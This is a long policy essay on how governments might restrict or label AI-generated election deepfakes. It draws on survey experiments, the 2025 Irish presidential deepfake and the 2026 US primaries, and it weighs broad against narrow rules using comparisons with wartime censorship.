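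The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by as much as if one reader in six had marked it down a single step. The drop was much smaller among readers who had first read about generative AI. It works out at about 0.08 of a point for them and about 0.24 for everyone else. Only 47 per cent of those asked said they had heard a great deal or quite a lot about generative AI, so the penalty may shrink as people get used to it.

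The label did not make people more worried about misinformation, and the sample was large enough that the experiment would probably have detected a rise of a tenth of a point. This is good evidence that one label does not make people suspicious of the news in general, although each person saw only one label on one article. The experiment did not test whether people gave too much credit to articles without labels. That matters in the European Union, where people who post deepfakes for personal reasons do not have to label them.

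General warnings seem to do more harm. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people identify manipulated videos and made them more likely to think real ones were fake. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which marking a text as misinformation reduced trust in unrelated information.

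One possible explanation for both results is that a label on one article applies only to that article, whereas a warning that deepfakes are spreading gives readers a reason to doubt whatever they see next. The studies covered different countries, media and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, an election authority would do better to identify a particular fake than to campaign for voters to trust nothing.

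Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing authentic evidence as fake, and the advantage they gain is called the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of real scandals and then read invented replies in which the politician called the story misinformation. The false denial won back some support, more than an apology or silence did, when participants had read about the scandal. It largely failed when they had seen video of it.

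The protection that video gave may not last. Participants had reason to think convincing fakes were hard to make, but the tools for making them have since become much better and cheaper. The experiments did not find that false denials lowered general trust in the media. They measured support for the politician who lied, so they do not show what happens to trust in an election authority that has to contradict the lie.

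Invented atrocity stories from the First World War later made some officials and journalists slower to believe true ones. That doubt followed years of false reports, but deepfakes could produce similar doubt sooner, because people need only know that a forgery is possible.

People also judge a warning by who issues it. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines. Some saw ratings from Ground News, a service that classifies the political bias of news coverage, and others saw ChatGPT's assessment of the headline. The Ground News ratings had a strong effect when the headline matched a reader's politics, but readers discounted them when it did not. ChatGPT's assessments had a more consistent effect. The experiment did not include a government label, but a government's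 opponents would probably resist one in the same way, as they did the police finding on Lai's voice.

### Marking more than the law requires

A company that fears a fine may restrict more than the law requires. The EU's requirement to mark AI output, which began to apply in August 2026, covers text as well as pictures and sound, and text is the hardest to mark. A text watermark usually works by slightly changing how often a model uses certain words, according to a secret pattern. Readers don't notice the change, but software that has the pattern can detect it in a long enough passage.

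The law exempts tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user wrote. This exemption is difficult to apply. Someone might ask a chatbot to correct the grammar in a letter, then shorten the letter, then rewrite one paragraph, and the software would have to determine when the letter stopped being the user's own. Because this rule fines companies for marking too little but not for marking too much, the policy least likely to lead to a fine is to mark everything. A watermark could then lead a teacher or employer to treat a person's corrected writing as a machine's.

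Regulators have a reason to include text. The Act's preamble refers to large-scale deception, fraud and manipulation, which a campaign of fake letters or news articles can cause without any images. The law also requires marking only as far as technically feasible.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explained in 2024 why it had not released a text watermark it had developed. The watermark was accurate and survived light paraphrasing, but people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. The company also worried that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. It had a commercial motive too, as nearly 30 per cent of users in a company survey reported by the *Wall Street Journal* said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a competitor did not.

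If people determined to deceive can remove a mark from AI-generated text, it will mostly remain on the writing of people who had nothing to hide. It may still help identify careless spammers, and it gives honest companies a shared way to label their output.

American newspapers in the Second World War also withheld more than they had to. The *Oregonian* held back a story about a Japanese submarine, though the army had not asked it to. Price could publicly warn editors against overcensorship because his office wanted the press to print whatever it safely could. A regulator that penalizes companies only for marking too little encourages them to mark too much, so it would need to state just as plainly what they should leave unmarked.

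### What is different from wartime

American postal censors in the Second World War also worked on a large scale, but a person opened each letter and made a decision, so the number of staff limited how much the state could read. Software has no such limit. One mistaken setting can mislabel millions of pictures before anyone complains, and nobody may be able to explain why the system treated a particular post as it did.

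Private companies enforced restrictions in wartime too, since voluntary censorship depended on newspaper editors. An editor who withheld a story gave up news the paper existed to print, and a rival might print it first, whereas a platform loses almost nothing by deleting one user's video. Editors were also deciding about their own pages and could campaign against a bad rule, as the Sydney newspapers did in 1944, while a person whose post a platform removes usually has neither a newspaper nor a lawyer.

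This arrangement makes it harder to predict whom people will blame. A user told that a post was removed "for legal reasons" may blame the company, the government or both. A government might escape blame for its own rule, or be blamed for a decision that no official made.

These rules also govern a technology that ordinary people use. Few citizens in 1917 ran a newspaper, so press censorship affected most of them only as readers, but a labelling rule may affect a pupil's homework, a shopkeeper's advertisement or a joke about a colleague. People who use AI every day may know enough to see when a rule makes no sense, but they may also be calmer about labels, as the British experiment suggests. In Taiwan, politicians from both parties used the tool they accused the other side of misusing, so neither party could easily present the matter as one of principle.

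### Where the evidence stops

These experiments measure belief in an article or a video, support for a politician, or worry about misinformation, but not trust in the government that required the label or issued the warning. A reader who thinks an AI-labelled article is less accurate may be grateful to the state for the information. The closest evidence is the 2025 survey on the EU's ban on Russian broadcasters, which found no clear loss of trust in EU institutions. That ban openly targeted a foreign state, whereas Taiwan's police were investigating a citizen who had mocked the president.

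The reactions in Taiwan came mainly from campaigning politicians. Polls of Lai's approval before and after the police visit could not isolate its effect, because the oil scandal was in the news at the same time and would have lowered his rating anyway. A survey experiment could do better. Researchers could tell one group that police had visited a satirist who imitated the president, tell a second group that the satirist had imitated an opposition leader, and tell a third group nothing. If trust in the police fell only in the first group, or only among the opposition's voters, that would suggest people were objecting to the side the restriction seemed to protect rather than to the restriction itself.

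## Weighing a proposed restriction against its cost

Taiwan's police investigated an imitation that could hardly have fooled anyone. Ireland had the opposite problem in October 2025, when a video made to deceive voters stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours in the last week of a presidential election.

### What doing nothing can cost

The Irish video imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. According to The Irish Times (2025), an AI copy of a newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, had withdrawn, and an AI copy of Connolly confirmed it. A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent then told viewers that Friday's election would not take place and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president.

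Facebook users viewed the video almost 30,000 times and shared it nearly 200 times. It also drew tens of thousands of views on X, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*. RTÉ reported similar fake bulletins on YouTube. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that the commission had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online" (RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*). If both accounts are right, officials found the fake quickly, but getting it taken down took most of the 12 hours. The media regulator told the same hearing that its role was to judge how platforms responded, not to ask them to remove anything.

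Connolly won with 63 per cent of first-preference votes to Humphreys's 29 per cent, according to International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*. She led by close to half a million votes, so she would have won easily even if every Facebook view had lost her a vote. But the 30,000 views equal about 2 per cent of the valid votes, and the same video could matter in a close race. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of Britain's Electoral Commission, said that a fake like this in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes".

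Almost 13 per cent of Irish voters spoiled their ballots, an unprecedented share. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, links this to an online campaign that included baseless claims that the election was rigged. Some of the campaign's posts used AI. But spoiling a ballot is also a legitimate protest, and voters had only two active candidates to choose from, so it is unclear how many spoiled their ballots because of the false claims.

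Researchers reported 85 posts to platforms as electoral disinformation, and the platforms acted on 13 (The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026)). Cunningham's *Social media firms seldom acted on reports of disinformation* (2026) adds that X had dropped its commitments to cut off advertising money for disinformation and tackle fake accounts. The researchers, not a court, decided what counted as disinformation, and some of the 72 posts that stayed up may have been lawful opinion.

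In California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting so that it seemed to show fraud, according to the Los Angeles County registrar (cited in Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*). *This image of blue-haired ‘California voter’ is AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) examines another fake from the same primary, a picture of someone stuffing a ballot box. People who believe such fakes may distrust the count and reject the result.

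However, one of the most prominent fraud claims about that primary did not depend on AI. Posts on X said that an update of 24,000 votes for mayor of Los Angeles had included none for the candidate Spencer Pratt. PolitiFact (2026) traced the claim to a momentary lag in the data on news websites. Pratt had gained votes in every official update. The Stanford political scientist Justin Grimmer analysed the updates separately and reached the same conclusion, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report in the Miami Herald.

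### Do deepfakes change votes?

The evidence so far suggests that AI-generated content has had little effect on election results. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. PolitiFact reached a similar conclusion about that year's American election. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies forged media, told PolitiFact that people who wanted to mislead voters had other ways to do so.

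Both assessments describe 2024, and the tools have improved greatly since then. The assessments also concern whole elections, but a fake that changes few votes nationally could still decide a local contest.

Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, assessed 112 articles in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had examined content that might involve AI. They judged that 46 of the false claims could cause or contribute to serious harm, such as street violence or losses to fraud. The other 66 had little or no such potential, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim. The study did not measure the harm the claims actually caused. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that seem important, so the share with little or no potential for serious harm is probably larger among all AI fakes.

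A fake can do damage even when people recognise it. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) quotes a warning that people who watch a fake of a public figure doing something bad may keep the bad feeling about that figure. The same article reports that constant vigilance tires people until they assume content is fake. A government that does nothing therefore leaves people doubting true content, as does one that issues too many warnings.

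### What the public will support

People generally support moderation for accuracy or safety. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about adjusting what AI systems produce, and these purposes had the strongest support in both countries. Support was weaker for correcting bias and for promoting an ideal of how society should be, especially in Germany. A rule against fake voting dates would fall into the popular group, unlike a rule against "divisive" content.

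Support for state enforcement is less secure. Calvert (2025) explains in *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech* that a Pew Research Center survey of 5,123 Americans, taken soon after Donald Trump returned to office, found falling support among Democrats for federal action against false information. Neither the Pew question nor the German and American survey covered a ban on election deepfakes, so neither shows how many people would want one.

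*Trump's anti-free speech rhetoric increases support for censorship among his voters* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that tested how far these views depend on party leaders. Matthew Hall, Tyler Leigh and Brittany Solomon recruited 1,305 American adults, half of whom had voted for Trump in 2024. One group read statements in favour of restricting speech, adapted from remarks by Trump and two of his officials. Another read the same statements with the meaning reversed, and a third read nothing. All participants then said whether the government should be allowed to censor media outlets, authors and speakers that attacked their own party.

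Trump voters who had read the statements against free speech became more willing to censor their critics, while everyone else became less willing. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the words to Trump or to an unnamed politician, perhaps because participants recognised the tone. Statements reversed to support free speech did not change Trump voters' views. The researchers measured opinions straight after participants read the statements, so the effect may fade, and the experiment concerned political criticism, not deepfakes. But it suggests that a president who campaigns for a restriction can win over supporters while alienating opponents.

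Republicans and Democrats disagree about removing false content even when they agree on the facts. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (2023) reports that Republicans who accepted that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. The study suggests that people may have picked up these preferences from their party's leaders.

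Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray found in a series of studies, *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false*, that Americans say they oppose censorship but will censor material that seems harmful and false to them, which often comes from their political opponents. Many people in a majority that favours removing "harmful falsehoods" may therefore have different falsehoods in mind.

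### A rule for weighing the two sides

These findings suggest that a restriction gains legitimacy if the harm citizens believe it prevents exceeds the loss from wrongful removals, visible bias and doubt cast on true content. Nobody can measure these four quantities in one unit, so this comparison serves as a guide to what to ask about a proposal.

The words "as citizens see it" matter because legitimacy is a belief. A government gains no legitimacy from preventing a real harm that citizens cannot see, while the people who suffer from its mistakes see them clearly. The Irish fake is a favourable case, because supporters of every candidate could see the harm in a false announcement that there was no election. When only one party's voters see the harm, a restriction raises the government's legitimacy among them and lowers it among everyone else.

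The rule describes legitimacy, not justice. American juries in 1918 thought Eugene Debs was dangerous, and most of the public may have agreed, but that did not make his ten-year sentence just. A government also needs protections for unpopular speakers that do not depend on how many people object to silencing them.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that people post 1,000,000 political clips during a campaign, of which 10,000 are deceptive and 990,000 are lawful. A broad rule catches 80 per cent of the deceptive clips and wrongly removes 2 per cent of the lawful ones. A narrow rule catches 30 per cent of the deceptive clips and wrongly removes 0.01 per cent of the lawful ones.

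| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive clips removed | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Lawful clips removed | 19,800 | 99 |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 71% | 3% |
| Deceptive clips left online | 2,000 | 7,000 |

Under the broad rule, seven in ten people who lost a clip would have a genuine grievance, even though an official could truthfully describe the rule as 98 per cent accurate on lawful clips. Lawful clips are so much more common than deceptive ones that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Under the narrow rule, a newspaper that investigates complaints of wrongful removal will usually find that the authority acted correctly.

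The narrow rule also has a serious drawback, since it leaves more than three times as many deceptive clips online as the broad rule. The broad rule removes 5,000 more deceptive clips but also 19,701 more lawful ones, roughly four lawful clips for each extra deceptive one. So someone who believes that one deceptive clip does more than four times as much harm as one wrongful removal should prefer the broad rule. That belief might be reasonable for false evacuation orders but hardly for satire.

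A count of clips also doesn't show how many people saw each one. If the narrow rule targeted the few fakes spreading fastest, it could prevent much more than 30 per cent of the views. And 99 mistakes could still cause a scandal if nearly all affected one party.

Deceptive clips may be far rarer than 1 in 100. If only 1,000 of the million were deceptive, the broad rule would remove 800 of them and 19,980 lawful clips, so 96 per cent of its removals would be mistakes. The narrow rule would remove 300 deceptive clips and about 100 lawful ones, so a quarter of its removals would be mistakes.

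A British trial gives some idea of the scale of the problem. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the Electoral Commission used AI to scan about three million posts during the local elections of May 2026. The system flagged 147. Staff reviewed them, found ten "really quite misleading", and referred those to the platforms or the police.

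The software therefore flagged about one post in 22,000 that staff did not refer, less than half the narrow rule's error rate. But if it had deleted everything it flagged, 93 per cent of the deletions would have been posts that staff chose to leave alone. Some of those 137 posts may have been real deepfakes too trivial to pursue, and nobody checked how many fakes the system missed. The figures still show why a person should look at a clip before anyone removes it.

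People find it difficult to identify AI too. The fact-checkers stated without reservation that AI was involved in 33 of the 112 Full Fact cases, and called it almost certain in 13 more. Voters who ask a chatbot may get little help. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves (Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

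### Six features of the cheaper systems

Six features tended to distinguish the wartime censorship systems that did little damage to governments' legitimacy from those that did more. The comparison covers only a handful of countries, with different wars and different enemies, so these features can guide the design of a restriction but are not a proven formula.

| Feature | Where it helped | What happened without it |
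|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject matter | The American press code of 1942 covered military facts | French censors could cut anything that might lower morale |
| An independent decider | Australia's High Court stopped the censors in April 1944 | Sydney's censors had ruled on criticism of their own department |
| Published rules | American editors and readers could both read the code | Ukraine cut three critical channels' digital signals without giving a reason |
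| Quick appeal | Byron Price's office gave rulings by telephone at any hour | Debs waited six months for the Supreme Court |
| No protection for officials from criticism | Price's press staff left editorial opinion alone | American readers did not learn for months that General Patton had slapped a soldier |
| An end date | Britain's 1939 emergency powers needed a yearly vote | The Espionage Act of 1917 is still in force |

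The end date is the weakest item, because a determined majority can renew almost anything, as Israel's parliament did with its law against Al Jazeera. The independent decider also needs qualifying, because Price was independent of the armed forces and the propaganda office but answered to the president.

Writers on today's platforms have arrived at a similar list without reference to war. McSherry (2026), in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes good moderation as balanced, targeted, transparent, swift and "swiftly appealable". McSherry thinks nobody can achieve this perfectly on a large scale, but platforms should come reasonably close. Powers Gardner and Cleland want laws that cover only concrete harms, require proof of intent to deceive, apply shortly before voting and protect satire.

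### A general label

A rule that requires a label on all realistic AI content is not narrow in subject matter, because it covers flattering portraits and harmless advertisements as well as forged confessions. But its mistakes do less harm than those of a removal rule, because people can still see the content. If software wrongly labelled the 19,800 lawful clips in the example, their makers would be annoyed and, as the British experiment on labelled articles suggests, some viewers would believe the clips a little less. The rule can also apply to ministers and their critics alike.

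The greater doubt is whether labels prevent much harm. The name of the account that posted the Irish fake, "RTÉ News AI", hinted that the video was AI-generated, but people shared it anyway. In the American midterms, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out his old social media posts. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in one corner, where many voters might miss them (The American Prospect, 2026).

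Even a large notice would have told viewers little about that video. Talarico had written the words but never recorded them, and "AI Generated" does not distinguish this from a video whose words are also invented. A more useful label would state what is false, for example "He wrote these posts but did not make this recording". Software cannot be relied on to write such a label, so the campaign would have to write it and face a penalty for getting it wrong.

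Labels also give campaigns something to accuse each other of. Axios reports that in 2026 New York's Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor, saying an AI advertisement lacked a label. A published standard for the wording and size of labels would let an official settle such a complaint quickly, without deciding whether the advertisement was fair.

A general label therefore passes most of the tests and does modest good. It can be permanent because its drawbacks are small enough to accept, though a review every few years would help as the technology changes. Legislators should not expect it to stop people who want to deceive, since they will leave the label off.

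### A ban before elections

A ban on all realistic AI campaign material, as in South Korea, does well on neutrality and on its end date, but it is too broad because it forbids much material that deceives nobody. Voters who see a harmless joke removed will think less of the authority.

A ban limited to false statements about the voting process does better. It would cover a false date, a false polling place, or a false report that a candidate has withdrawn. The Irish fake and the New Hampshire calls in Joe Biden's voice would both fall under it. An election authority can check such a statement against its own records within minutes, whatever tool was used to make it. Rangarajan draws a similar line, saying that his commission should not referee the claims candidates make about each other and should concentrate on statements that could undermine the running of the election.

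Old laws may not cover every such case. The jury that acquitted the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls heard that the national party did not recognise the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. Powers Gardner and Cleland blame rules that fitted the facts badly, and would rewrite them to cover the conduct, with or without AI. Their rules would apply mainly to campaigns and paid consultants. That limit makes sense for punishment, but a rule for removing content with the same limit would not have covered an anonymous account like the one in Ireland.

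Acting quickly enough is the hard part, because finding the person responsible for a fake usually takes weeks or months. The British commission wants to warn candidates within three hours of a serious fake appearing, because Rangarajan thinks that is how long a fake takes to go viral. Under a workable arrangement, an election authority independent of the government would ask for removal at once, publish the request and its reason the same day, and defend it before a judge within 24 hours if the person who posted the clip objects.

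Mistakes in the last days before an election do serious harm, even when a company makes them. On 17 October 2026, during a push for early voting, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, for several hours. Meta said it was a mistake and denied interfering. McSherry reports that many people criticised the suspension, including Meta's own Oversight Board. An honest error that silences the president's opponents during voting looks like bias, and a correction the following week would not have repaired the damage.

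Fakes about the vote count need different treatment, because they usually appear after polling day and accuse election officials of wrongdoing. A ban could extend into the count, as California's AB 2839 did for 60 days. But the officials asking for removal would be protecting themselves, and a voter who already suspected fraud would take the removal as proof.

Officials can answer such claims instead. *County elections officials deploy a tool in the midterms to dispel misinformation* (Tat, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles County registrar's office had five people watching social media in June 2026. When a post on X claimed that officials had rejected tens of thousands of ballots from Pratt's supporters, the office replied that it had challenged about 9,700 ballots for mismatched signatures and nearly 3,000 for missing ones, and had told all those voters how to fix the problem. Orange County's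 registrar published a 30-second video about the audit in which its staff count more than 11,000 ballots by hand. If footage has been altered, an office could publish the original beside the fake.

Replies don't reach everyone. Fact-checkers easily disproved the claim about Pratt's missing votes within days, using public data. But DiResta found in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that no correction appeared through Community Notes, which a witness in the California lawsuit had praised as a milder alternative to the law. An election office that relies on replies needs its own channels and a following built before the election.

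### Emergency removal during an armed attack

During a missile attack, a fake video might show the president ordering the army to surrender, as one of President Zelensky did, or the civil defence service sending people down a road that the enemy is shelling. The harm would be immediate and obvious to almost everybody, so restricting such videos is the proposal most likely to gain a government credit with the public.

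The power to remove AI-generated content need only cover fabricated orders and safety instructions attributed to a public authority. That authority knows whether it issued them, so an official can check with one telephone call. The official should call before removing anything, because deleting a genuine evacuation order as a fake could kill people.

An independent decision-maker is much harder to find in the first hours of an attack. The army or the president's office would in effect be judging its own case, and either might later disown a real order that turned out badly. A law could reduce that danger by requiring the authority to keep a copy of everything it removes, log the time and reason, and send the file to a court within 48 hours. The public should learn of each removal at once, with a plain statement that the order was false. The correction matters more than the deletion because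 copies would keep circulating on Telegram and similar services.

The law would also have to state that it does not cover footage of damage, casualties, shortages or unfinished shelters. Such footage embarrasses a government, and a minister under pressure would be tempted to call it harmful. If some of it helps the enemy aim, the legislature should deal with it in a separate law on military facts. That law should exempt officially released information, which Ukraine's new decree does not do.

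The power should lapse after perhaps 30 days unless parliament renews it, and before each vote the government should publish how many clips it removed and how many removals the court reversed. Without these figures, members have little to judge by, and in a popular war they will vote to renew it. With those limits the proposal does well on the test of harm, but it depends more than the other two on the good faith of the people using it.

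### Objections to the wartime comparison

Wartime censors mainly withheld secrets, while rules on deepfakes target falsehoods. A censor who kept a convoy's sailing date out of the papers did not have to decide what was true, and Price's staff refused to vouch for the truth of any story. An authority that removes a video as deceptive does have to make that judgment. On this view, we can learn little from the wartime system that did the least damage to legitimacy, because its censors did not try to judge what was true.

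The second part of the objection is that the case for restriction is weaker for falsehoods, which other people can rebut, than for secrets such as ships' sailing dates, which nobody can take back once the enemy has them.

Much of this is right. The nearest wartime parallels to a law against falsehood are the Espionage Act's clause on false statements and the British prosecutions for defeatist talk, and both did badly. But part of the comparison still holds, because the authenticity of a recording is a separate question from the truth of a political claim. A state can rule on whether a candidate spoke the words in a recording, much as it can rule on whether a signature is forged, without ruling on whether the candidate is corrupt, which is a matter for argument. It should still act only when people are likely to be deceived about something that matters. A rule against all inauthentic recordings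 would also cover satire, such as the recording that used President Lai's voice for a talking carcinogen.

A further objection is that information threats, unlike wars, do not end. Price could stop when the war was won. Ahmed recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. That sort of campaign will never have a formal end. A power that lasts "until the threat is over" is therefore permanent, and the EU's ban on Russian outlets is already close to permanent.

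Restrictions on AI-generated content should expire on a set date, such as the end of an election or of an emergency order, rather than last as long as the foreign threat does. Any rule that has to last indefinitely should meet the standards of ordinary peacetime law, without appeal to an emergency, and be mild enough for people to accept from a government they voted against. Labels might meet that standard, as Britain's advisory notices to editors seem to have done for more than a century, but a standing power to delete political videos almost certainly would not.

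Wartime governments also had the help of a common enemy, which is missing in an election. In 1942 Republicans and Democrats both wanted the convoys to arrive, and Britain had a coalition government. In a campaign the parties oppose each other, the government is itself competing, and voters will look first at whose video was removed. The American experiment on censorship and party suggests that voters will take their cue from their own party's leaders. So an election authority needs more independence than Price had, and votes from both sides give a law an advantage that its wording can't.
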